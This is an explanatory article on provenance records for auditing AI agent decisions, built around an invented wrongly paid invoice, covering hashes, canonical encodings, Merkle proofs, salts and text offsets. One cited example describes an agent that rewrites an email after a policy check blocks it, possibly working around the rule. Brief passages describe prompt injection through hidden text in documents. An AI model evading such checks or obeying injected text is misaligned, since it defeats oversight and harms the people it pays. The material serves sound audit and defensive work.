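# Provenance Records for Auditing AI Decisions: Hashes, Offsets and Timestamps

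## What a provenance record is and what a review asks of it

A provenance record is a stored account of where the data behind a decision came from, how it changed on the way, and which decision used it. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), the data model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) recommends for such records, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a piece of data. Readers use a record mainly to judge how far they can trust the data.

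Provenance records have become more important because software now acts on what it reads. AI agents pay invoices and refuse insurance claims, and when one makes a costly mistake, a reviewer has to work out what it relied on, often weeks later, when the databases have changed. A provenance record makes this possible by linking each data item (any piece of content the system reads or produces on the way to a decision) to its source. The record contains a hash that identifies the exact content, an offset that gives its position in the source, and a timestamp.

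### A wrongly paid invoice

In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. On 3 March 2026, at 14:31 UTC, the agent pays an invoice to a bank account that does not belong to the supplier. Before paying, it read four data items: a passage from the PDF of the supplier's contract, the supplier's row in the company's database, a language model's summary of the supplier's file, and a risk score from an outside service. The supplier complains that no money has arrived, and the company asks somebody to find out why.

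The reviewer first asks what the agent read. The supplier's row in the database may have changed since the agent read it at 14:31 on 3 March. The reviewer then asks where each input came from: which file the passage was in and where in that file, who last edited the row, which documents went into the summary, and what data the risk service used.

The reviewer also wants to know whether anyone altered any of these items, and when. The date matters as much as the change itself. If someone changed the account number in the row on 2 March, before the agent read it, the agent may have followed false data. If someone changed it on 4 March, after the agent read it, the agent saw something else, and the change might even be an attempt to shift the blame. Finally, the reviewer wants to know which of the four items available to the agent affected the payment, since perhaps only one, or none, caused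 the money to go to the wrong account.

### How data reaches an agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and ordinary software carries it out. The software gives the model a text, called the context, which contains the instructions, the task and any data collected so far. The model outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a database query. When the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the run ends, here with a payment. The model's only other source of information is its training, so a full copy of the context at the moment of decision would show everything the agent had read during the run.

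A contract can run to hundreds of pages, which is too much to put into the context each time, so companies use retrieval. Software extracts the text from each document and cuts it into chunks, passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A second model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When the agent needs the payment terms, the software computes an embedding for the query, finds the chunks with the closest embeddings, and copies those chunks into the context. So in the invented case, the agent read a chunk that one program had cut from text another program had extracted from the PDF, possibly months earlier, and never opened the contract itself.

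Ingestion means bringing outside content into a system's own store in this way. Enrichment means adding derived content to what the store already holds. The summary of the supplier's file is enrichment, and so is the risk score, which an outside firm calculated from data that the company may never see. The database row went through fewer steps, because the agent queried the supplier database directly.

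*Data Provenance*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, repeats the AI company Cleanlab's observation that origin tracking typically begins at ingestion. That is a sensible starting point, but it misses any changes made earlier. If a forger altered the contract before it reached the company, the record will still correctly trace the agent's passage to the forged document.

### What a hash and a signature guarantee

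A cryptographic hash function turns content of any length into a fixed-length string called a digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is a single risk score or a whole contract. Changing one character of the input produces a completely different digest.

*Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three properties that an approved hash function should have. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. Without it, a fraudster could prepare an honest contract and a dishonest one with the same digest, get the honest one approved and swap in the other later. Second preimage resistance protects a contract that already exists, because an attacker cannot feasibly find a different file that matches its digest. Preimage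 resistance means that, given a randomly chosen digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.

NIST puts the collision resistance of SHA-256 at 128 bits, so an attacker would need about 2^128 operations, or 3 × 10^38, to find a collision. Its second-preimage resistance is 256 − L(M) bits, where L(M) = log₂(len(M)/512) and len(M) is the length of the message in bits. A one-megabyte contract has about 2^23 bits, so L(M) is 14 and the second-preimage resistance is 242 bits.

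Cryptographers test the security margin of SHA-256 by attacking weakened versions of it. The full function has 64 steps. Li, Liu and colleagues achieved the first practical collisions on a 35-step version, four steps further than anyone before, in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (2026). Practical collisions on the full function are still some way off. NIST deprecated an older function, SHA-1, in 2011, and a reviewer should give less weight to a record that relies on it.

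If the recorder (the software that writes the provenance record while the agent runs) stored a digest of the contract at 14:31, and the file on disk gives the same digest today, the file's content is the same as it was at 14:31. The matching digest doesn't show who wrote the contract or whether its terms are genuine. Someone who can replace both the file and the stored digest can do so without creating a mismatch.

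A digital signature links content to a signer. The signer holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check what the signer signed. In practice, the signing software usually hashes the content first and signs the digest. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who made it, so the signer cannot easily disown it later. These uses depend on the private key having stayed private. A signature also doesn't show that the content is correct, so a signed risk score can still be wrong.

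Some newer signature schemes are designed to withstand quantum computers, and a company that must keep records for decades may want one. Unreleased versions of Anthropic's model Claude recently helped find theoretical weaknesses in one of these schemes, ML-DSA, as More reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI finds flaws in post-quantum encryption*. The attack needs far too much computing power to threaten ML-DSA at its current settings, and outside cryptographers advised people to keep adopting it.

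### Logs, audit trails, lineage and provenance

The company in the invented case almost certainly keeps logs already, but they may not be enough for an audit. NIST's *audit log* entry describes a chronological record of system activities. For the payment, that might be a few lines showing a document search, a database query, a call to the risk service and a transfer at 14:31. NIST's *audit trail* entry sets a higher standard, requiring a record sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events from beginning to result. Many logs fall short because they show that a query ran but omit what it returned.

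Unlike a log, which records events, data lineage maps how data moves between systems and what each step does to it. For example, supplier documents go to a text extractor, then to the document store, then to a nightly job that writes summaries. People use "lineage" and "provenance" loosely, and the two overlap, but lineage usually describes whole datasets and recurring jobs. It could show that the nightly job reads the supplier's folder without showing which documents went into the summary the agent read on 3 March. A provenance record connects an individual data item to an individual decision.

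*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, makes a similar distinction for AI agents. A trace is the collection of things that a run consumed and produced. Provenance adds the relations among them, each with a stated type. A log preserves order, but the order alone does not establish that the row from the database query influenced the payment that came just after it. The survey also separates events from content, which logs often combine in one line. The call to the risk service is an event, with an actor and a time, while the score it returned is content. With separate entries, a reviewer can see that the call went through normally and still ask whether the score was right.

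### Entity, activity and agent

The W3C model, PROV, describes all of this with three types. In Moreau and Missier's definitions, an entity is a physical, digital or even imaginary thing with some fixed aspects. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity, or what another agent does.

In the payment case the contract passage, the supplier row, the summary, the risk score and the payment order are entities. Retrieving the passage, writing the summary and deciding on the payment are activities. The word "agent" needs some care, because PROV uses it more broadly than AI researchers do. The payment agent is an agent in the PROV sense too (the standard has a subtype, software agent, for running software), but so are the company, the employee who last edited the supplier row and the firm behind the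 risk score. A small part of the record, in a simplified version of PROV's own notation, might look like this:

```
used(payment-decision, supplier-row-at-14:31)
wasGeneratedBy(payment-order, payment-decision)
wasAssociatedWith(payment-decision, payment-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(payment-agent, company)
```

The last line records delegation. Under PROV's definition, whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome, so the company is still partly responsible for the payment even though software made it.

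The first line deliberately names the row as it stood at 14:31. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) uses the example of a web page that people edit over time. The page in general is one entity, and each version is a further entity that the record links back to it. The supplier row works the same way. A record that mentions only "the supplier row" omits the version, which is what the reviewer most needs.

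Their primer also has a worked example similar to a review. A blogger, Betty, suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics, so she fetches the article's provenance and traces it backwards. The chart came from an illustration step, which used figures that an earlier step had grouped by region, using a government dataset and a list of regions. Derek, acting for a chart company, was responsible for both steps. Betty now knows where an error could have entered and whom to ask. The payment reviewer can trace back from the payment order in the same way.

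The walk can't always show what a result derives from. Moreau and Missier point out that if an activity used one entity and generated another, the second need not derive from the first. For example, a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, the payment decision used all four data items, but the account number on the payment order may derive from only one of them. PROV doesn't specify how to establish that a derivation took place, so a link between an item and a decision needs a type and some indication of where the link itself came from.

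### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Who should be held responsible for the payment is a separate question from what the record contains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability means the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing and judging what happened. The company can order an audit after the complaint, but it had to make the system auditable before 3 March.

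On their account, an auditor must settle five things: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A system can fail on any one of these while doing well on the rest. For example, if the log shows that the agent queried the supplier database but omits both the query and the row that came back, nobody can recover what the agent learned.

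Context is easier to overlook. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the record contains only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or worked around the rule. A missing detail can also make compliance impossible to determine, as when company policy requires a second person to approve any new bank account but the record has no field for approvals.

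The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which nearly follows from the paper's definitions. In ordinary life, people assign responsibility without evidence of this kind, and the company may well owe the supplier its money whatever the logs contain. But without that evidence, the company cannot find out which part of its system failed.

### Who might have altered the data or the record

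All of this depends on nobody having tampered with the record. Nian and colleagues compared existing approaches and found only two with tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Wang and colleagues found no report of such protection in the observability and provenance systems they reviewed, and concluded that a trace is only as trustworthy as the party holding it. The reviewer therefore has to decide whom to suspect, since a safeguard that stops one kind of tamperer may not stop another.

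An outside attacker, who has no account on the company's systems, can send in a doctored contract for the company to ingest or interfere with the risk service. Digests taken at ingestion will expose later changes to the stored text, provided the attacker cannot also alter the digests. They cannot detect that a document was already false when it arrived.

An insider has legitimate access, so a clerk who maintains supplier data can change an account number with an edit that looks like any other. A database administrator might be able to change the row and the digest stored beside it so they still match. Signatures make this harder if the administrator cannot use the signing key. A hash chain, in which each record holds the digest of the one before, also makes it harder.

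The payment agent could itself be compromised. It reads text written by strangers, and a language model may treat a sentence hidden in a document as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. Wang and colleagues also mention research showing that attackers can target an agent's stored state. A compromised agent acts with its real permissions, so its payments look authorised, and its own explanation of them is weak evidence. If it can write to the provenance record, the record is suspect too, which is a good reason to keep the agent from accessing the recorder.

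The operator, the company itself, is the hardest case because it runs the database and the recorder, sets the clocks and holds the keys. After a loss, it may want to convince the supplier, an insurer or a court that its data was in order. It could rewrite the entire record, recompute every digest and sign the result again, and the new version would pass every internal check. To detect this, a reviewer needs an anchor, which is a digest of the record that the company gave to an outside party before the dispute began. An anchor protects only what the company chose to record.

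## How hashes identify the content a system read

A matching SHA-256 digest shows that content is unchanged, but not where it came from or whether it is true or safe. If a fraudster hides an instruction in the supplier's contract as white text on a white page, the recorder hashes the file with the hidden text in it, and the digest will match at every later check.

A digest also covers only the bytes that somebody hashed. The payment agent read a chunk, not the contract PDF itself, so a digest of the PDF alone can't show what reached the model.

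### Four digests for one passage

The recorder can hash the original file and then the result of each step on the way to the agent's context:

```
h1 = digest of the PDF file
h2 = digest of the text extracted from the PDF
h3 = digest of the chunk cut from that text
h4 = digest of the exact string placed in the context
```

The reviewer can hash a stored copy and compare the result with the recorded digest to see whether the copy has changed since the recorder hashed it. The reviewer can also rerun a step, such as the extraction, and hash its output to see whether it still matches the recorded digest.

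If the PDF no longer matches h1, someone has replaced it or saved it again. This can be innocent, because many programs write a new modification date into a PDF whenever they save it. If the text extracted from the new file still matches h2, the wording the agent relied on hasn't changed, although a picture or a signature might have.

If the PDF matches h1 but a fresh extraction doesn't match h2, the likely cause is the extractor. A newer version might read a two-column page in a different order, or misread a digit in a scanned table. To tell an upgrade from a fault, the reviewer needs to know which version ran originally, so the recorder should store the extractor's name, version and settings next to h2.

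A mismatch at h3 points to the chunk store. Someone with access to the store could change an account number in one chunk without changing the PDF or the full text. The agent would then read the false number, but h1 and h2 would still match. To catch this, the recorder has to hash the chunk when it enters the store and again when the agent retrieves it.

The text can also change in the last step, because software often adds a heading to a chunk, removes line breaks, or cuts off the end to save space. Suppose the chunk's last sentence says the supplier must confirm any new bank account in writing. If the software cut that sentence, the agent would never see the rule. The stored chunk would still match h3, and only h4 would show that the agent read a shorter version.

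Proposed formats for agent records cover some of these levels. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that logs each action an agent takes, along with content hashes of the sources it retrieved. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with an optional digest of the input to each action, which is closer to h4. If h4 is the only digest and it doesn't match, the reviewer can tell that something changed but not at which step.

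### Canonical form

Files have fixed bytes, but a database row doesn't. When the agent queries the supplier database, software writes the row out as text, often in JSON, a common format for structured data. These two lines contain the same data:

```
{"supplier": "S-104", "terms_days": 30, "discount": 4.50}
{"discount":4.5,"supplier":"S-104","terms_days":30}
```

Two lines that record the same row will have different digests if their keys are in a different order, their spacing differs, or one has 4.50 where the other has 4.5. A software update could cause any of these changes, and a reviewer who compared the digests would wrongly conclude that someone had edited the row.

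The remedy is a canonical form, one agreed way of writing the data as bytes. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, RFC 8785) defines one for JSON. Its rules remove the spaces between elements, sort the keys at every level, and write each number in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. Lists keep their order because it can carry meaning. The second line above is in this form.

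JCS can change long bank account numbers because it treats every number as a double-precision value, which can't represent every whole number above about 9 × 10^15. The JSON number 9007199254740993, for example, comes out as 9007199254740992. A hash check couldn't distinguish two accounts with these numbers, because their digests would be the same. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing long numbers as strings to avoid this.

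CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation) is a binary format that can hold much the same data as JSON. The RFC Editor's *RFC 8949 CBOR* (2020) includes rules for deterministic encoding, which serve the same purpose as JCS. The rules require the shortest possible form for whole numbers and lengths, and they sort keys by their encoded bytes. The encoding of a short string starts with its length, so "z" (617a in hexadecimal) comes before "aa" (626161), whereas JCS puts "aa" first.

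CBOR also has separate types for whole numbers and floating-point numbers. If an application treats 1 and 1.0 as interchangeable, its designers must choose whether to encode 1.0 as the single byte 01 or the three bytes f93c00. *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (Bormann, 2025), a draft meant to settle such choices, keeps the two types separate, so the floating-point number 1.0 is always encoded as f93c00.

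| | JCS | Deterministic CBOR |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One line of JSON text | Binary data |
| Keys "aa" and "z" | "aa" comes first | "z" comes first |
| 1 and 1.0 | Same bytes | Depends on the application's rules |
| Very long whole numbers | Can lose digits unless stored as strings | Exact |
| Two encodings of "é" | Different bytes | Different bytes |

The last row of the table concerns Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. The two forms look identical on screen but have different bytes, so the same supplier's name can have two digests. Unicode normalisation converts text to one of these forms. JCS leaves strings as they are, and CBOR compares text byte by byte. Deterministic CBOR has no rule that removes this kind of variation, although Bindschaedler and colleagues say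 it does.

A recorder can normalise text before hashing it, for example to the common form NFC, which generally uses the single character. This makes sense for comparing names between databases but less so for h4, because a language model may process the two forms differently and the reviewer wants to know exactly what the model received.

Keeping the original bytes is often simpler than converting the data to a canonical form. *CBOR Serialization and Determinism* (Lundblade, 2026) points out that most applications that hash or sign data don't need deterministic encoding, because the recipient gets the same bytes that the sender hashed. If the recorder stores the exact text of the supplier's row, the reviewer can hash that text directly. A canonical form becomes necessary when the reviewer fetches the row again to compare it with the old digest. The record should then name the scheme, since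 JCS and CBOR give different digests for the same row.

### Proving that a chunk belongs to a document

A Merkle tree condenses the digests of all a document's chunks into one digest, the root, and allows a short proof that a particular chunk is in the document. If the recorder kept a list of the digests instead, anyone checking one chunk against the document would need the whole list, which can have hundreds of entries for a long contract.

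Suppose the contract has five chunks and the agent read chunk 3. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define a suitable tree for public logs of website certificates. In their scheme, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings of bytes, the tree looks like this:

```
A = H(0x00 ‖ chunk 1)
B = H(0x00 ‖ chunk 2)
C = H(0x00 ‖ chunk 3)
D = H(0x00 ‖ chunk 4)
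E = H(0x00 ‖ chunk 5)

AB   = H(0x01 ‖ A ‖ B)
CD   = H(0x01 ‖ C ‖ D)
ABCD = H(0x01 ‖ AB ‖ CD)
root = H(0x01 ‖ ABCD ‖ E)
```

The digests A to E are the leaves, and those below them in the listing are inner nodes. At each split, the left side takes the largest power of two smaller than the number of leaves, so five leaves divide into four and one, and E joins the other four only at the root. C differs from h3, the plain digest of the same chunk, because C is computed with the extra byte in front of the chunk. A recorder that uses both digests must label them.

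To prove that chunk 3 is in the contract, the company gives the reviewer the chunk, its position, the number of chunks, and the three digests D, AB and E. The reviewer then does the following:

1. Hash chunk 3 with the byte 0x00 in front, which gives C.
2. Combine C with D to get CD.
3. Combine AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. Combine ABCD with E and compare the result with the root in the provenance record.

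If the two roots match, the chunk was in the document when the recorder built the tree. The reviewer doesn't need to see the other four chunks, which helps if the rest of the contract is confidential. The proof for chunk 5 is even shorter because it contains only ABCD.

A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes, so the proof for chunk 3 is 96 bytes. Doubling the number of chunks adds one digest to the proof. For a contract with 1,000 chunks, a proof needs at most ten digests, or 320 bytes, while the full list of leaves would take 32,000 bytes. The same structure works for the entries of a log.

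### Two mistakes in building the tree

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent a forgery. Without them, AB would be the hash of A and B joined together. A fraudster could present those 64 bytes as a chunk of the contract and supply a valid proof, with CD and E as the remaining digests. The reviewer would then accept a chunk that was never in the document. With the extra bytes, the same data has a different hash as a chunk than as an inner node, so the proof fails.

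Here the false chunk would be gibberish, which limits the harm. The harm can be serious in Bitcoin, whose tree has no such separation. *Revisiting Bitcoin's Merkle Tree Security* describes how an attacker could forge proofs of nonexistent transactions and use them to remove all users' voting power in Core Chain, a system that relies on such proofs. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*, newer trees in Bitcoin use slightly different hashes for different parts of the tree, which reduces the risk of confusing them.

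The other mistake is in how some programs handle an odd number of leaves. They copy the last leaf, so that three leaves A, B, C become A, B, C, C. A document that contains the third chunk twice then has the same root as the document that contains it once. Bitcoin had this flaw, which *CVE-2012-2459 (block merkle calculation exploit)* (2012) disclosed after at least 80% of the network had protection against it. In the payment case, the reviewer couldn't tell from the root whether a clause adding a late fee appeared once or twice.

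Laurie and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the odd leaf unpaired. Bindschaedler and colleagues copy the last leaf, but they also give each event record a sequence number, so a verifier who checks the numbers would notice a repeat. A recorder that hashes chunks without sequence numbers lacks this protection.

### Recordings and images

Exact digests work badly for media. Suppose the supplier's file had included a recorded phone call in which someone read out new bank details. If a messaging service compressed the recording on the way, the copy that arrived would sound the same but have a completely different digest.

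A perceptual fingerprint is a short string of bits computed from how something sounds or looks. *MERKLESPEECH* (Ono, 2026) computes one for every two seconds of speech. The software measures the sound's frequency content, multiplies the measurements by a fixed random matrix, and turns each result into a 1 or a 0 depending on its sign. Small changes in the sound tend to flip only a few of the 256 bits, so a system can treat two recordings as the same if the number of bits that differ is below some threshold.

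If the threshold is too strict, the system rejects harmlessly compressed recordings, and if it is too loose, it accepts edited ones. Ono also warns that such fingerprints are not collision-resistant in the cryptographic sense, so two different recordings may share one.

Ono tests a strict version of fingerprint matching, which hashes each fingerprint with SHA-256 to make a leaf of a Merkle tree, so a single flipped bit breaks the match. Ono also adds a watermark to recognise recordings that have gone through ordinary processing. This signal is embedded in the sound, identifies its issuer and is designed to survive resampling and moderate noise. If the watermark is readable but the fingerprint doesn't match, the speech came from the issuer but has changed since.

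Tolerant fingerprints are risky for payments. Changing one digit of an account number on a scanned invoice alters only a few pixels, so the original and altered invoices might well have matching fingerprints. A recorder should therefore keep an exact digest of the file the agent processed, and use a fingerprint only to find other copies of it.

### Sources that change

The contract PDF is a fixed file, so if the company keeps it, a reviewer can hash it again months later. An edit to the supplier's row, however, can overwrite the old values. If the recorder stored only a digest of the row at 14:31 and today's row doesn't match, the reviewer knows that something changed but not whether it was the account number or the phone number. The reviewer also can't reconstruct the old row from the digest.

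The recorder therefore needs a snapshot, a stored copy of the source exactly as it was when the agent read it. For a database query, the snapshot should include both the query and the rows it returned, since a correct row from the wrong query could also have caused the error. For the risk service, it should contain the full response, because the firm may give a different score later.

A web page's digest can change from one minute to the next even though nobody has edited the article, because the page may show a new advertisement or the current time on each visit. It helps to keep both the page as the server sent it and the text the software extracted. The extracted text is usually more stable and is closer to what the agent read.

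Snapshots take up space, but a recorder can reduce this by filing each one under its digest, so that a contract used in a thousand payments is stored only once. Snapshots also raise privacy concerns. Sharif's format keeps raw inputs and outputs out of the audit record and allows them only in a separate system with its own access controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues also keep the full content outside their log, encrypted, and note that publishing a digest doesn't guarantee that anyone can obtain the content. A reviewer has only the digests if the separate store is empty when a dispute begins.

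Without a snapshot, a digest can only be used to check whether a candidate version of the content is the one the system read. If a backup from 2 March contains one account number and today's row another, the reviewer can hash both versions of the row and see which matches the digest. But every field must be exactly as the system read it, including minor ones such as the time of the last edit.

### Digests that people can guess

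An outsider can use the same method to discover private data. If a record contains the plain SHA-256 digest of an eight-digit bank account number, a computer that calculates ten million digests per second can try all 100 million possible numbers in ten seconds and find the one that matches. Dates of birth are even easier to find, since a century has only about 36,500 of them. This doesn't require a flaw in SHA-256, which is hard to reverse only when there are too many possible inputs to try.

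Sharif's format replaces raw inputs with plain SHA-256 digests to preserve privacy. This works reasonably well for a long, unpredictable prompt, but not for a short value. For example, the document's sample input digest begins 9f86d081884c7d65, which anyone can recognise as the start of the SHA-256 digest of "test". The proposal does acknowledge that hashed data may still be personal data.

One remedy is a keyed digest such as HMAC, a standard method that mixes a secret key into the hash. Without the key, an outsider can't test guesses. The same account number always gives the same result under the same key, so the company can still find every payment that used that number. But anyone who obtains the key can test guesses against all the records at once.

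A random salt is the other common defense against someone guessing a hashed value. The recorder generates a fresh random string, say 16 bytes long, for each item and hashes it together with the value. Two records of the same account number then have unrelated digests. The salt has to stay secret, because someone who knows it can include it in each guess. For an audit, the company can hand over the salt and the value for one item without exposing the others.

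Even if the content is encrypted, a digest of the unencrypted version can help someone guess it. The log in Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype contains such a digest for each event. If most of an event's content is predictable, someone with access to the log could guess the rest and check each guess against the digest. Merkle proofs carry a similar risk. The proof for chunk 3 includes D, the digest of chunk 4, so if chunk 4 is a standard clause with only a price missing, the recipient could try likely prices until one produces D. Adding a secret salt to each leaf prevents this.

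The company must keep its keys and salts as safe as its snapshots, because nobody can check a keyed or salted digest without them. If a person asks the company to erase their data, it can delete the value and every copy of its salt but keep the digest in the record, because nobody can use the digest to test guesses without the salt.

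## How offsets locate a passage in its source

A digest of the supplier's contract identifies the file but not the passage the agent read. Suppose the agent read a 1,600-character chunk of a 240-page contract with about 520,000 characters of text. A reviewer with only the digest would have to look through the whole contract for that chunk. A search for "account number" might find a clause on page 87 and an annex that replaces it, and the reviewer couldn't tell which the agent had seen.

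If the record also holds the chunk's digest, h3, the reviewer could hash every stretch of up to 1,600 characters and look for a match. This would take about 830 million attempts, which a computer can manage. Storing two numbers at ingestion makes the search unnecessary.

### Cutting and hashing the passage

For text, an offset is usually a pair of positions, start and end. The Web Annotation Data Model, W3C's standard for attaching notes to parts of a document, counts from zero and excludes the character at the end position, so 4 to 7 in the alphabet selects "efg". The passage's length is therefore end minus start, and a passage that starts at 1,600 immediately follows one that ends at 1,600, with no overlap.

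In the payment case, say the agent's chunk runs from 188,160 to 189,760. The reviewer can then check it against the stored text of the contract:

1. Hash the full extracted text and compare the result with h2.
2. Cut out the characters from 188,160 up to but not including 189,760.
3. Hash them and compare the result with h3.

If both digests match, the chunk is that exact stretch of the contract's text. If h2 matches but h3 doesn't, either the offsets are wrong or the chunk differs from the text it came from. The reviewer can read the contract's text at that position even if nobody kept the chunk.

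Software can run a similar check before it accepts a passage. Trickle Labs' *Provenance model* describes one in riverbank, a program that extracts facts from documents. Each fact needs start and end offsets and an excerpt, and riverbank rejects the fact if the excerpt differs from the text in that range. The sample on the page would fail because its range, 142 to 198, covers 56 characters, but its excerpt has 47. The check rules out invented quotations, and Trickle Labs writes that it makes fabricated citations impossible. However, a program could still attach a genuine quotation to a fact that the quotation doesn't support.

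### What counts as one character

Programs count text in different units. Take the string "Café 🙂 IBAN", and suppose a recorder wants to store where "IBAN" starts. (An IBAN is an international bank account number.)

| Unit | "é" stored as one code point | "é" stored as two code points |
|---|---|---|
| Code points | 7 | 8 |
| UTF-16 units | 8 | 9 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 11 | 12 |

A code point is the number that Unicode assigns to a character. If offsets count code points, "Café" takes up positions 0 to 3, the first space 4, the emoji 5 and the second space 6, so "IBAN" starts at 7. If they count UTF-16's two-byte units, "IBAN" starts at 8 because the emoji needs two units. UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per code point. If offsets count those bytes, "IBAN" starts at 11 because "é" needs two bytes and the emoji needs four. If the text stores "é" as a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, all three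 offsets for "IBAN" increase by one.

The word runs from 7 to 11 in code points. A program that reads those numbers as UTF-16 units gets " IBA", and one that reads them as bytes gets the last three bytes of the emoji and a space, which isn't valid text. With an account number, the same error could turn "20481937" into " 2048193". If the program then removes the space, the result looks like a complete number, one digit shorter than the original.

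Such mix-ups happen easily because Python indexes strings by code point, JavaScript and Java by UTF-16 unit, and Go and Rust by byte. Fluid Framework, a library for shared editing, reports changes to text in code points, and according to its documentation, developers should convert the counts before using them as string indices. Contracts contain many curly quotation marks and long dashes, each of which takes three bytes in UTF-8 but is one code point. If 2,000 of them precede the clause, its byte offset is 4,000 higher than its code-point offset.

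W3C requires offsets to be counted in code points. It also advises against starting or ending a selection inside a grapheme cluster, which a reader sees as one character, such as an "e" with its combining accent. Its rules for text call for normalisation before counting, and they specify removing HTML tags and decoding character entities, but they don't specify a Unicode form such as NFC. Without the unit and the Unicode form, the offsets 188,160 and 189,760 are ambiguous, so a recorder should store both along with the extractor's name and version.

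### Pages, rows, streams and recordings

For a reviewer who opens the PDF itself, a page number and a bounding box (a rectangle around the passage) are more useful than a character count. The notations that W3C lists include one for PDFs, with the example `page=10&viewrect=50,50,640,480`, where the last four numbers give the rectangle's left edge, top edge, width and height. A box also works for a scanned page, which has no text until a program recognises it. Boxes also have a unit problem, because this notation measures from the top left of the page, while PDF files by default measure from the bottom left, in units of 1/72 inch. Page numbers can mislead too. If the contract opens with ten unnumbered pages, the page with "87" printed on it is the 97th in the file.

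A database row's position in its table is a poor locator because sorting or inserting rows can change it. The primary key and column name, such as supplier S-104 and `account_number`, are more stable. The recorder should add a row version, such as a counter that goes up with every edit. If the agent read version 17 and the row is now at version 18, the reviewer knows that someone has edited it since and can find the old account number in the snapshot.

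Companies often send changes between systems as a stream of events. Apache Kafka, a common program for this, divides each stream, or topic, into partitions and numbers the events in each partition in order. This number is also called an offset. Several partitions can each have an event number 88,412, so the record needs the topic, the partition and the number. If the supplier's bank details reached the database through such a stream, these three values identify the event that changed the row. Kafka deletes events after seven days by default, and a supplier may take longer than that to complain, so the recorder has to keep a copy of the event.

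In audio and video, a timecode locates the passage. The notation `t=30,60` selects the part of a recording from 30 to 60 seconds. For transcripts, Google Cloud's *Annotation* defines a start and end time for each word, measured from the beginning of the audio, such as "3.5s". A reviewer can use these times to go from an account number in the transcript of a phone call to the moment when the caller read it out. Trimming four seconds of silence from the start of the file makes every timecode wrong by four seconds. If the record uses frame numbers, it also needs the frame rate, because frame 750 comes after 30 seconds at 25 frames per second but after 25 seconds at 30 frames per second.

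### How offsets drift

An offset is valid only for the version of the text on which the program counted it. A chunk number is even less durable, because if the company shortens its chunks from 1,600 characters to 1,000, chunk 168 becomes a different passage. Elastic, which makes search software, tells developers in a tutorial to regenerate the index each time they change the splitter's settings. If the company then discards the old index, the store no longer contains the chunk that the agent read on 3 March. The character range still locates the passage, as long as the company has kept the extracted text.

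Overlapping chunks cause a different kind of confusion because the same text can appear in two of them. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval package whose sample settings cut text into windows of 1,600 characters with a 30% overlap, which makes it less likely that a cut separates related information. The overlap is 480 characters, so each full window starts 1,120 characters after the one before, and about 43% of a long document (480/1,120) ends up in two chunks.

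Suppose the account number in the contract runs from offset 188,420 to 188,428. With these settings, it is in the chunk that starts at 187,040 and again in the one that starts at 188,160. If the agent retrieved both, the offsets show that they contain the same eight characters of the contract, so a reviewer can tell that they are not two separate sources for the number. The overlap can also help the reviewer notice a change, because a clerk who alters the number in one chunk and forgets the other leaves two versions of the same eight characters.

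A new PDF parser can change the offsets of every passage even if the contract hasn't changed. If the old parser dropped a 35-character footer from each page and the new one keeps it, the account number on page 87 moves by 3,010 characters, because 86 footers come before it, and now starts at 191,430. In the new text, the old range contains eight unrelated characters. Changes in how a parser orders columns or rejoins words split at the end of a line shift passages by irregular amounts.

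Sometimes a chunk differs from the source range it came from. For example, the text splitters in LangChain, a widely used library for building AI applications, have an option to add a header to every chunk, according to a guide hosted by Mintlify. The hash of the passage cut from the source then doesn't match the hash of the chunk. The recorder can avoid this by computing h3 before the splitter adds the header and using h4 for the full string.

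Some libraries omit offsets unless a developer asks for them. In an older LangChain reference page, the setting that stores a chunk's start position is off by default. LlamaIndex's *TextNodeParams* lists optional start and end positions for each chunk. In the forum post *Start char idx*, a LlamaIndex user reported that the start position was present in version 0.7.13 but always empty in 0.8.29. An upgrade like that could leave a company with months of records without offsets, and it might not notice until a dispute.

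### Storing a quotation as well as a position

W3C describes its position selector, the start and end pair, as "very brittle" when the source changes. Its other main tool for text is the quote selector, which stores the passage itself (`exact`), a little of the text before it (`prefix`) and a little of the text after it (`suffix`). For the account number, the two together might look like this:

```
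start:   188420
end:     188428
prefix:  "shall pay into account number "
exact:   "20481937"
suffix:  ", held in the Supplier's name"
```

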